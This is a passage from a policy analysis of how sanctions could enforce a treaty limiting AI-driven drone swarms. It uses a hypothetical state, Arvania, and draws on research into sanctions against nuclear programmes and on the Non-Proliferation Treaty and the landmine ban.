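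Food, medicine, medical equipment and parts for water systems would stay exempt at every step, without a separate licence for each shipment. At least one Arvanian bank would remain connected to foreign banks to pay for these goods. The coalition's finance ministries would promise in writing not to punish foreign banks that handled these payments in good faith, and auditors would check the payments. Exemptions can also cover needs other than survival. When the Council banned flights from Libya in 1992, it still let pilgrims fly to Mecca.

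The members would review the sanctions every six months, on dates fixed in advance. The body's staff would report on the drones and on medicine imports, food prices and child deaths. If medicine imports had fallen by more than 20%, the members would have 30 days to repair the payment channel or suspend step 4.

Millar and colleagues recommend sunset clauses, which end sanctions on a set date unless someone renews them. The expiry of the Mali sanctions in 2023 shows the risk, since Arvania could wait for the sanctions to end. A compromise would be to let step 4 expire after two years unless two-thirds of the votes cast favour renewal, while steps 2 and 3 continue until Arvania complies. The broadest measures would then have to be justified again before many years of harm to civilians had built up.

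Arvania would also know from the start what it had to do to end each measure:

1. When inspectors have sealed all 10,000 drones and production has stopped, the copper ban and the banking exclusion end.
2. When Arvania has destroyed the drones under supervision, the asset freezes and travel bans end.
3. After 12 months of inspections without a new violation, Arvania regains its licences and its vote.

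Each measure would end 30 days after the inspectors confirmed the relevant condition, unless two-thirds of the votes cast were against ending it. No single government could then hold up relief under the treaty, which should raise r. Coalition members would have to put the same terms into their own laws. If Arvania rebuilt the swarm, a new finding would restore the measures that had been lifted.

Lifting the copper ban first would give away much of the members' leverage before Arvania has destroyed any drones. Keeping the ban until the end would require Arvania to disarm completely before it received anything of value. Sealed drones are easier to recover than destroyed ones, so the members could insist on permanent cameras and short-notice visits in exchange for early relief.

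A published schedule also gives Arvania time to prepare. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions hurt most when the target does not expect them, which is a reason to impose every sanction at once. But that would remove the threat of harsher sanctions later and put civilians at risk before Arvania had a chance to comply. Members could publish the triggers and dates but keep the list of companies secret until the day of the freeze. They could do less about stockpiles of motors and chips, which Arvania may have built up years before the inspectors arrived.

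## What sanctions have done to weapons programmes

The schedule for Arvania assumes that heavy sanctions, or the threat of them, can change a government's mind. Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about 4% to 56%, mainly because researchers count different cases and define success differently.

### Four counts of success

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known count of sanctions cases, covering 1914 to 2000. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) reviews the cases in an earlier edition of that book and rejects most of the successes. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) adds cases in which a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, covers only UN sanctions and scores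 each aim separately.

| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174, scored as 204 because some had several goals or phases | The sender got at least part of what it wanted, and sanctions made at least a modest contribution | 34% |
| Pape | 115, from the 1990 edition of the same book | The target made a significant concession after the sanctions or the threat, and nothing else explains it better | 4% (5 cases) |
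| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412, with a known outcome in 1,024 | The target gave in, at least partly | 27% of all cases, 37.5% of known outcomes |
| Morgan and colleagues, loose | The same | The target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% of all cases, 56% of known outcomes |
| Targeted Sanctions Consortium | 56 episodes in its first report | The UN largely achieved the aim, and sanctions contributed | In later work, 10% for coercing and 27% for constraining or signalling |

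Hufbauer and colleagues give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions helped. They multiply the two and count a product of 9 or more as a success. A partial result (3) with a modest contribution (3) therefore passes, while a complete result (4) with only a minor contribution (2) scores 8 and fails.

Sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when the state imposing them wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, and about 30% of the time when it wanted a new regime or a major change of policy. They also worked more often when the two sides had been on cordial terms (46%) than when they had been hostile (19%). According to Pape, the earlier edition gave nuclear non-proliferation as an example of a modest goal. A government that thinks its survival depends on the bomb would not see that goal as modest,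 so the 51% rate is probably too optimistic for weapons programmes.

Some of these patterns may be weak. *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Drury 1998) reanalysed the earlier data and found that most of the relationships behind the book's advice were not statistically significant. In the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues accept this for several factors but still find that three matter: the difficulty of the goal, the target's type of government and its relations with the sender, and the cost to the target.

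Pape re-examined the 40 cases that the 1990 edition counted as successes. He concluded that force, or the threat of it, had settled 18 of them. India, for example, imposed sanctions on the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948, but its army then conquered the territory in four days. In 8 more cases the target made no real concession, 6 were trade disputes, and the evidence on 3 was unclear, which left 5 successes.

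Pape credits sanctions only when they work without force, so his test suits a government that wants to know whether sanctions can replace war. Hufbauer and colleagues also credit sanctions that helped alongside other pressure. Pape excludes embargoes that only weaken a target's armed forces, so Step 2 against Arvania, which would mainly cut off parts for the swarm, could work as intended and still not count as a success under his test.

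Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, disputed the recount, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. According to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), optimists pointed out that the book's own figure of 34% was higher than sceptics had claimed, while sceptics questioned the method and asked how impressive the figure was.

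The data of Morgan and colleagues are most useful on threats. Of the 576 cases that ended in a concession or a settlement, 262 ended before anyone imposed sanctions. If all these outcomes count as successes, which is a loose definition, threats alone worked in about 46% of the 567 cases in which no one imposed sanctions, and imposed sanctions worked in about 37% of 845 cases. But almost half of all the cases are trade disputes, in which the target gives up money rather than a weapon.

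Cooperation also seems to help. By the strict definition, sanctions by several countries worked in 51% of cases, compared with 31% for a single country. Heinrich, Kobayashi and Morgan tested many possible causes of success on data from the same project. Only two, the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target, were consistently linked to success for both threatened and imposed sanctions. These findings favour a multilateral body, but governments may also find it easier to agree on cases they expect to win.

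### Miller's study of nuclear programmes

Unlike these counts, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, looks at weapons programmes separately. Miller argues that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting one.

American threats of sanctions became more believable in 1976, when Congress began passing laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring the most sensitive nuclear technology without adequate safeguards. A government that could once hope the president would overlook its programme now had to expect a penalty written into law.

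Miller used three kinds of evidence. He ran statistical tests on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 to see whether those that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat of sanctions was credible. His measure of dependence included trade, aid and military ties. He also compiled a new list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

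In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller counted 22 cases of sanctions imposed on programmes that had already started, and only 3 (14%) succeeded. But no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses both findings in reviews of the book, to which Miller replied.

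The two findings fit together because of a selection effect. Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear weapon. Twelve depend on the United States and would lose more from sanctions than the weapon is worth to them. The other 8 would lose little. Once the threat of sanctions is credible, the 12 never start a programme. The other 8 start anyway, and the United States sanctions them all. One gives up because it loses more from the sanctions than it had expected.

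The policy stopped 13 of the 20 governments, or 65%, but only 1 of the 8 that were sanctioned, or 12.5%. The other 12, the easiest cases, stopped without anyone having to impose sanctions, so they do not appear in a list of sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares judging the policy by imposed sanctions alone to judging speed limits by counting tickets and ignoring the drivers who slow down.

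Most general counts also omit this effect. Morgan and colleagues deliberately left out most standing legal threats, such as a law that promises sanctions on any state that tests a nuclear device. Counting every state that never tested one as a success would have greatly exaggerated how well threats work.

By Miller's logic, imposed sanctions can still succeed if a government miscalculated. It may have started its programme before the threat of sanctions was credible, as he says South Korea and Taiwan did, or it may have expected milder sanctions than it got, as he says Iraq and, for a time, Iran did.

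### Doubts about the deterrent effect

This argument could be used to count every state without a bomb as a success. In the example, the record would still be 12 states without a programme and 1 success in 8 if the 12 dependent governments had never wanted a weapon. Dependence on the United States makes this a serious possibility, because a country with American troops on its soil has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington but also has less need for its own bomb.

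Miller responds by comparing the periods before and after 1976. American troops and aid were present in both, so protection alone does not easily explain why dependent countries stopped starting programmes. But two other things changed at about the same time, so the comparison may mislead.

Fuhrmann suspects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, caused some of the effect that Miller attributes to American law. Miller replies that he accounted for treaty membership in his statistics, and found that membership and dependence on the United States each reduced the chance of a programme. He adds that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the American laws did not.

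The main exporters of nuclear equipment also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, as Julia Macdonald points out. Fewer countries may have started programmes because they could no longer buy what they needed. Miller doubts this explanation, because export controls should have affected every buyer, not only America's friends. The Soviet Union also belonged to the group.

Jayita Sarkar, the most sceptical reviewer, questions whether the threat was as firm as Miller says. The Carter administration kept sending India nuclear fuel after a 1978 law restricted such exports. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it overlooked Pakistan's nuclear work and gave the country military aid. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but says it was much stricter than before 1964, when the United States rarely threatened anyone and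 considered helping France build its arsenal.

Miller also concedes that he has little direct evidence of what the governments concerned were thinking, so he mostly infers their reasons from their actions. Andrew Coe and Macdonald still find his main claim convincing. The before-and-after comparison and the pattern among American allies make a deterrent effect likely, but the treaty, the suppliers' controls and the threat of sanctions came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

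### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing one of its two army divisions from the country. It planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold loans for a nuclear power station and warned that the alliance was at risk, while Canada held up the sale of a reactor. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

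The table that Pape reproduces from Hufbauer's earlier edition lists the threat against South Korea as a success that cost the country's economy nothing, as one would expect when a threat works without being carried out. But South Korea faced a hostile neighbour and relied on American soldiers, so the warning about the alliance may have mattered more than the loans.

Taiwan's programme followed China's first nuclear test in 1964. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, Taiwan promised to stop extracting plutonium. The pressure cost its economy 0.1% of national output, according to the same table. Secret work resumed in the 1980s and ended in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

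Taiwan is therefore a weaker success than the count suggests. According to Macdonald, its leaders may have persisted because they believed the American threats but feared that the United States would abandon them whatever they did, or because they thought they could keep the work secret. In either case, the pressure lasted only because an insider exposed the violation.

### Libya and Iraq

The United States banned almost all trade with Libya in 1986. The Security Council imposed a flight ban and an arms embargo in 1992, and later restricted oil equipment, to make Libya hand over suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its own sanctions the next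 year.

Gaddafi wanted foreign investment in his oil industry, so sanctions probably contributed to Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. But Libya announced the decision nine months after the invasion of Iraq and two months after Western governments seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to the country. Gaddafi's engineers had also made little progress with the equipment they already had. The case is at best unclear by Pape's test, because the sanctions had lasted for years and a military threat came shortly before the concession.

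Iraq faced much heavier sanctions. The Security Council imposed an almost complete embargo four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That December, two of the researchers who wrote *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* told Congress that sanctions would probably make Iraq leave Kuwait, though perhaps only after one to two years. A US-led coalition attacked in January 1991, so the prediction was never tested.

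After the war, the Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition for ending the embargo on its oil. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes, but sanctions were only part of the reason. Bombing had wrecked some facilities, and inspectors found and destroyed much of what remained. The embargo better explains why Iraq did not rebuild, because it could not freely import parts or spend its oil income. In the consortium's terms, the sanctions constrained Iraq more than they coerced it. They also caused severe hardship for Iraqi civilians.

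### North Korea

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its production of plutonium. In return the United States promised fuel oil, help with two power reactors and an easing of sanctions. The freeze lasted eight years. The United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium, as Miller recounts in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

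The Security Council then imposed sanctions on North Korea and tightened them after later tests. In 2016 and 2017 it banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited the country's oil imports. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and now has an arsenal that can threaten its neighbours.

North Korea is the clearest failure of sanctions among the national cases. It was already poor and isolated, had little trade with the United States to lose, and could rely on China for most of what it needed. Sanctions may have slowed its weapons programme by making parts and money harder to get, but nobody knows how fast the programme would have gone without them. Its only long pause came from a deal that offered North Korea benefits.

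### Iran, from the first sanctions to the missing uranium

For two decades the United States acted against Iran mostly alone, with little effect. A 1996 law set penalties for foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but Washington waived them for European firms. Hufbauer and colleagues note that Iran therefore kept its access to Western money and technology.

Sanctions on Iran tightened after the Security Council joined in 2006. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and had Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. The sanctions hurt Iran's economy, but over the same years it increased its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000.

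Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of those centrifuges, gave up almost all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. Miller argues that broad multilateral sanctions had cost Iran more than it expected, but accepts that the benefits on offer also mattered. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether, and in 2013 Iranians had elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who promised to end the country's isolation.

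In 2018 President Trump left the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% typically used in weapons. The restored sanctions at first cut Iran's oil exports more deeply than the pre-2015 sanctions had, but they produced no new agreement. After the American withdrawal, Iran had less reason to expect that a concession would bring lasting relief, though its leaders may also have expanded the programme to gain bargaining power.

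Israel and the United States then turned from economic pressure to force. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and American aircraft bombed three sites on 22 June. Iran stopped most cooperation with the inspectors, and in September the UN sanctions returned through the snapback clause. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again from February to April 2026.

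Shortly before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the IAEA's yardstick would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The bombing damaged the plants but left outsiders less sure of what Iran still had. Under the deal, inspectors had known where Iran's uranium was, but the agency has not been able to verify the stock since the attacks.

Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, weighs both the chances that measures against nuclear programmes will succeed and the risks they inadvertently create. The missing uranium is one such risk. The later sanctions also cannot be judged on their own, because if Iran never rebuilds, the reason could be the sanctions, the bombing or a decision that nobody outside the government knows about.

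### Broken promises of relief

Miller, who documented the success of sanctions, has since become more pessimistic about them. He argues in a CNAS publication that the United States spent decades making its threats believable but has undermined its promise to spare governments that comply.

His evidence comes from Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. Iran is the strongest case, because it lost its sanctions relief while it was complying. Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it dismantled its weapons programmes, and in 2003 the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active. North Korea waited years for promised benefits, but it had also broken the spirit of its agreement.

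Gaddafi fell in 2011 after a NATO air campaign that Washington supported. He had already enjoyed years of sanctions relief, and NATO intervened because of his attacks on an uprising, not because of his old weapons programmes. A dictator deciding whether to disarm may not care about that distinction, and North Korean officials said that year that Libya's fate showed the danger of giving up such weapons. But North Korea already had the bomb and good reason to look for a justification for keeping it.

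Iran's 2015 deal is evidence against a strong version of the argument. Iran signed it four years after Gaddafi's death and twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, so earlier broken promises did not prevent the deal, even if they made it harder. The effect may be hard to find in statistics, because few governments face this decision and each has other reasons for what it does.

Miller recommends involving Congress in each agreement, since members of both parties are less likely to overturn a deal they helped approve. He also wants governments to offer export credits and clear legal advice so that companies resume trade once sanctions end. His third proposal is to put the weapons programme ahead of other disputes. This goes further than keeping demands separate, because it may mean lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons.

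Relief also has to depend on what the target does. Coe observes that American inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both governments expected to receive them even if they continued their programmes. A body regulating AI weapons could therefore fail by withholding relief from a state that complied or by granting it to one that did not.

### What carries over to AI weapons

The strongest lesson for AI weapons is that sanctions have deterred governments from starting programmes more often than they have stopped existing ones. The body should therefore write its penalties into the treaty before many states have large swarms. It is already late for smaller systems, because many armies own loitering munitions or targeting software, and a new threat against them would resemble the 22 cases, of which 3 succeeded. Swarms of 10,000 drones that choose their own targets are still rare enough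 that deterrence is possible.

A clear treaty would also help. Fuhrmann suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty made sanctions easier to justify because it defined what governments should not do.

The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and drones is how quickly a country can build them. Iran's dispute with nuclear inspectors has lasted more than twenty years, giving other governments time to impose sanctions, negotiate and try again. Russia reportedly planned to build 11,000 strike drones in one month of 2026. The Security Council took 15 months to impose sanctions on Iran after the IAEA's first finding, and in that time a country producing drones at Russia's planned rate could build 165,000. Few countries have Russia's factories, but one with a tenth of that output would need only about nine months to build 10,000.

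Morgan and colleagues found that about half of all sanctions cases end within a year and three-quarters within 2.7 years. That is quick compared with the time it takes to develop nuclear weapons, but slow compared with the time it takes to build a drone swarm. Sanctions might still persuade a government to dismantle its drones afterwards, but Miller's record suggests that this is harder than stopping it from building them. The body would therefore have to threaten penalties early, when inspectors first find undeclared factories or unusually large orders for parts.

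Nuclear programmes are also easier to detect than AI weapons programmes. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, explains that a country with nuclear power buys equipment from abroad, builds reactors that spies can watch and usually accepts international safeguards. These activities make a secret weapons programme more likely to be discovered. A drone factory can occupy an ordinary industrial building, and a team adapting an AI model to design a pathogen may need only a few offices and rented computers.

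Miller adds that sanctions do more economic damage to a country if it has a nuclear energy programme. The same could be true of AI. A country whose hospitals, banks and factories run on foreign chips and cloud services would lose a great deal if suppliers cut it off, so the threat of sanctions should deter it more than it would deter a country that uses little AI. The effect would weaken as countries learned to make their own chips or ran models they had already downloaded.

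A state can also reverse a concession on AI weapons more easily than one on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and ship it out of the country, and the state would then need months or years to enrich more. Arvania could destroy all 10,000 drones in front of witnesses and keep a copy of the software on a memory stick. If its factories still stood, it could have a new swarm within a year of the sanctions ending.

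## Which states must take part

Arvania could build a new swarm only if someone sold it motors, cameras and chips, so the effect of sanctions depends on which countries impose them. A body with 150 members could still fail if one large supplier stayed out.

### Suppliers, bankers and protectors

A few countries could deny almost anyone the chips that train and run large AI models. American companies design most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

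Taiwan is not in the UN, and China, which claims the island, would object if it joined the body as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and the body could take the same approach.

The body needs China most for regulating drones. Chinese firms dominate the market for small civilian drones and many of their parts, and they supply the chips that have replaced American ones in some Russian Shahed drones. If China ignored a rule on drone swarms, most of the supply would remain unrestricted.

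Financial sanctions depend on the United States, because banks almost everywhere need access to dollars, and on the European Union, which can order SWIFT to disconnect a bank. China has its own system for payments in yuan, so a sanctioned state that sells to China can do without dollars for part of its trade.

The body also needs the states that could protect a violator. Russia and China can do so with a veto, but a large customer can also do so by continuing to buy the violator's exports. The Greek outlet To Vima reported in May 2026 that Xi Jinping had told Donald Trump that China would not give Iran military equipment. But China showed little sign of ending its purchases of Iranian oil, which kept Iran's economy going under American sanctions.

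### When outsiders replace the lost trade

Suppose Arvania earns $10 billion a year from copper, and the members ban all imports of it. Some countries outside the body keep buying, but they demand a 20% discount because Arvania has few other customers. In the deterrence model, let each lost billion add 4 to the cost (C), so that losing the full $10 billion makes C equal 40. The programme is still worth 10 to the government.

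The last two columns use the earlier probabilities: a 60% chance of detection, a 70% chance that sanctions follow, and a 50% chance that relief follows and lasts.

| Share of the copper that outsiders buy | Income lost | C | Expected cost of starting a programme | Expected value of relief for ending one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 40 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | $9.2 billion | 36.8 | 15.5 | 18.4 |
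| 40% | $6.8 billion | 27.2 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| 80% | $3.6 billion | 14.4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

If outsiders buy 10% of the copper, the sanctions lose little of their force. At 40% the threat still deters, but narrowly, and at 80% neither the threat nor the promise of relief is worth as much as the programme. With these figures, the threat fails once outsiders buy more than about 51%. Without the discount it would fail at about 40%, so a ban helps even if it only makes evasion expensive.

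The size of the members matters more than their number. If outsiders buy 80% of the copper and one of them buys 50% of the total, the expected cost rises from 6.0 to 12.8 when that country joins, provided nobody else buys its share. If ten small countries that each buy 1% joined instead, it would rise only to 7.4.

Substitution works differently when sanctions aim to deny parts. Suppose Arvania imports all its drone motors and could build 10,000 drones a year under free trade. If outsiders replace 10% of the motors, a swarm of 10,000 takes ten years to build. At 40% it takes two and a half years, and at 80% it takes 15 months. But a drone needs all its parts, so members that control a single essential one could stop production even if outsiders sold everything else. Such a part is hard to find in a cheap drone. The large chips used to train AI models are a better candidate.

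China's response to American chip controls shows how a state can develop substitutes over time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, because it was building its own. He also thought China was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both statements may be true, since a worse chip can replace a better one in many uses. Trump made the exporters' usual argument the same day, saying that if America did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

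China could also supply countries that the body had sanctioned. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones (Asia Times, 2026). These partnerships would give a country cut off from American technology another possible source, though they are not meant for evading sanctions.

### A small importer, a middle power and a great power

A target's own industry and the states friendly to it determine how much of the lost trade it can replace and how likely sanctions are. The table applies the copper example to three invented targets. It keeps the chance of detection at 60% and the programme's value at 10, although a great power would probably value its weapons more.

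| Target | Chance that sanctions follow | Share of lost trade replaced | Expected cost | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer | 70% | 10% | 15.5 | Yes |
| Middle power with its own drone industry | 50% | 40% | 8.2 | No |
| Great power with a veto | 10% | 80% | 0.9 | No |

A small importer buys its drones, chips and cloud computing abroad, so a refusal to sell may stop its programme even if its leaders do not change their minds. It is also the state that costs other governments the least to sanction. A powerful protector would change this, as North Korea's trade with China shows.

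The middle power can build the drones itself, so an arms embargo does little. Members would have to cut off its banking or exports, but some of them will be its customers or allies. For example, UN investigators repeatedly found that Turkey, a NATO member that sells drones to many countries, had broken the Libya embargo, but the Security Council never imposed sanctions on it. In the table, the threat of sanctions would deter the middle power if the chance of sanctions rose from 50% to about 62%. A treaty with automatic penalties might raise it that far.

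No such improvement helps with the great power. Even if sanctions were certain to follow detection, the expected cost would be only 8.6.

### Why the leading military powers are hardest to sanction

The states with the most advanced military AI include those that make the goods the body would withhold. American companies design advanced AI chips, so other countries cannot cut the United States off from them. Those countries would also disrupt their own hospitals and banks if they gave up American cloud services. A ban on Chinese drone parts would leave many buyers without an easy replacement.

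Great powers can also retaliate in ways that a small copper exporter cannot. In 2025 China responded to American trade measures by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers use in the magnets of electric motors. The two countries later agreed to a truce.

A great power can be sanctioned, as Russia was after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments bypassed the UN Security Council and froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The sanctions made Russia's war more expensive, but it kept fighting and expanded its drone production, partly with Chinese components. Sanctions on a great power therefore have some effect, but they are a poor way to make it give up a weapon it considers vital.

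### Why governments would join

The most obvious motive for a state to accept limits on a weapon is fear of facing that weapon itself. A government that could build 10,000 drones may still prefer a limit that also stops its neighbour from building them. But two rivals can both want a limit and still break it, because each fears being the only one to comply.

Suppose each rival scores 3 if neither builds a swarm and 1 if both do. A government that builds one alone scores 4, and its rival scores 0. Without inspections, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose there is a probability *d* that inspectors detect cheating early enough for the rival to catch up. The cheat then scores 1 instead of 4, so its expected score is

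4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

A state gains by cheating only if this exceeds 3, so *d*, the chance of detection, must be below one in three. If *d* is higher, both sides can keep the limit without anyone imposing sanctions. This kind of mutual limit suits great powers, because the penalty for cheating is the rival's own swarm. But a score of 0 might mean losing a war, and a government facing that risk may not accept a two-in-three chance of discovering the cheating too late.

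Access to technology could attract states that have little fear of swarms, but only if they cannot get it elsewhere. A country that can get chips and models from China without inspections has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for American technology.

Security guarantees address a state's reason for wanting the weapon. Members could promise air defences or military help to any member attacked with a forbidden swarm. An ally of a great power may believe such a promise, but other states have reason to doubt it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Britain, Russia and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. The 1994 agreement obliged nobody to fight for Ukraine, so a body offering guarantees would need to specify what its members must send and how soon.

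### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines most of these incentives. It opened for signature in 1968 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members accept IAEA inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

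Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check the non-nuclear states' precise promise to forgo nuclear weapons, but the five recognized nuclear states' promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline or inspectors. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer let it expire if the five kept their weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through deals between Washington and Moscow, but none of the five has disarmed.

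Almost every country joined anyway. Many worried more about a neighbour's bomb than about the bombs the five already had, and others relied on an American or Soviet alliance. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. France and China stayed out until 1992, which suggests that a treaty can start without some great powers and bring them in later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which qualified because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other state could rush to test a bomb and qualify. If an AI treaty let states keep any swarm they owned when it took effect, governments would have a reason to build one during the negotiations. A past cutoff date would remove that reason, but it would be harder to apply to swarms because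 a drone fleet leaves no record as clear as a nuclear explosion.

Giving benefits to non-members can also undermine the bargain. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to countries without full inspections, although India had tested bombs and had never joined the treaty. India could then keep its bombs and still receive the civilian technology that other states had joined the treaty and given up the bomb to obtain.

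The alternative is to set the same limit for every state, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by banning the same weapons for every member. Russia and the United States both destroyed their declared stockpiles under it. A common cap on swarms would be fairer than two classes of membership, but the states with the most to lose would have to give up more, and some of them would refuse.

### The case against the body

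Opponents can argue that the plan misjudges what governments want. Many armies found they could do without chemical weapons, which are specialised, but better AI can improve almost everything an army does. A general who gives it up cannot know how much he has lost until a war begins. American officials say openly that they intend to stay ahead. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, notes that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy in early 2026 to make American forces "AI-first". In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese military also wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

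The charge of hypocrisy is just as serious. Washington has called Iran and North Korea rogue states, but not Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. A government that remembers this will ask whether an inspector's report would protect it or be used as an excuse to attack it.

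A limit on swarms could also mainly constrain weaker states. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine resist a much larger army. If the body banned large swarms but allowed bombers, aircraft carriers and AI targeting software, poor states would lose an inexpensive defence while rich states kept their expensive weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council could also have other states punished while vetoing any Council sanctions on themselves.

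On this view, having a body that binds only weak states is worse than having none, because it would make the strongest states' advantage look lawful, and civilians in poor countries would suffer under the sanctions.

Some of these objections have good answers. Rivals do accept limits when each gains from the other's restraint. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, and they kept that agreement for the rest of the Cold War. They had also submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. That second example supports both sides of the argument, because the rivals cooperated, but they did so to keep a weapon from everyone else.

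Judging every member's conduct by the same threshold, instead of calling some states "rogue", would make selective accusations easier to expose. Members could still be less willing to punish an ally than an enemy.

Weak states may also gain from a rule that strong states ignore. A small country is often in more danger from a neighbour of similar size than from a distant great power, and a limit that restrains both neighbours makes each safer. This is a good reason for the two of them to join, but it does not justify sanctions on a third country that refused to sign, while a great power builds the same weapon unpunished.

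The legitimacy objection therefore holds against a body whose rules exempt the great powers. It is weaker against a body that has equal rules but enforces them unevenly, a fault shared by most international law. Drafters can reduce the unfairness by limiting the largest military powers' weapons in the same treaty, even if the only likely penalties for those powers are a public finding that they broke the rules and the loss of votes and licences.

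### A treaty among willing states

States that want equal rules need not wait for those that oppose them. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Canada then invited governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Negotiators met in Oslo that September under rules that allowed them to adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

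More than 160 states eventually joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not, but legal trade in the mines almost stopped and many members destroyed their stocks. Supporters conclude that a ban can change what armies and manufacturers consider acceptable even if the great powers do not join.

The treaty's weakness became clear when members felt threatened. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced they would leave the treaty so they could use mines to defend their borders. A ban on drone swarms would face this pressure sooner, because armies already consider drones essential.

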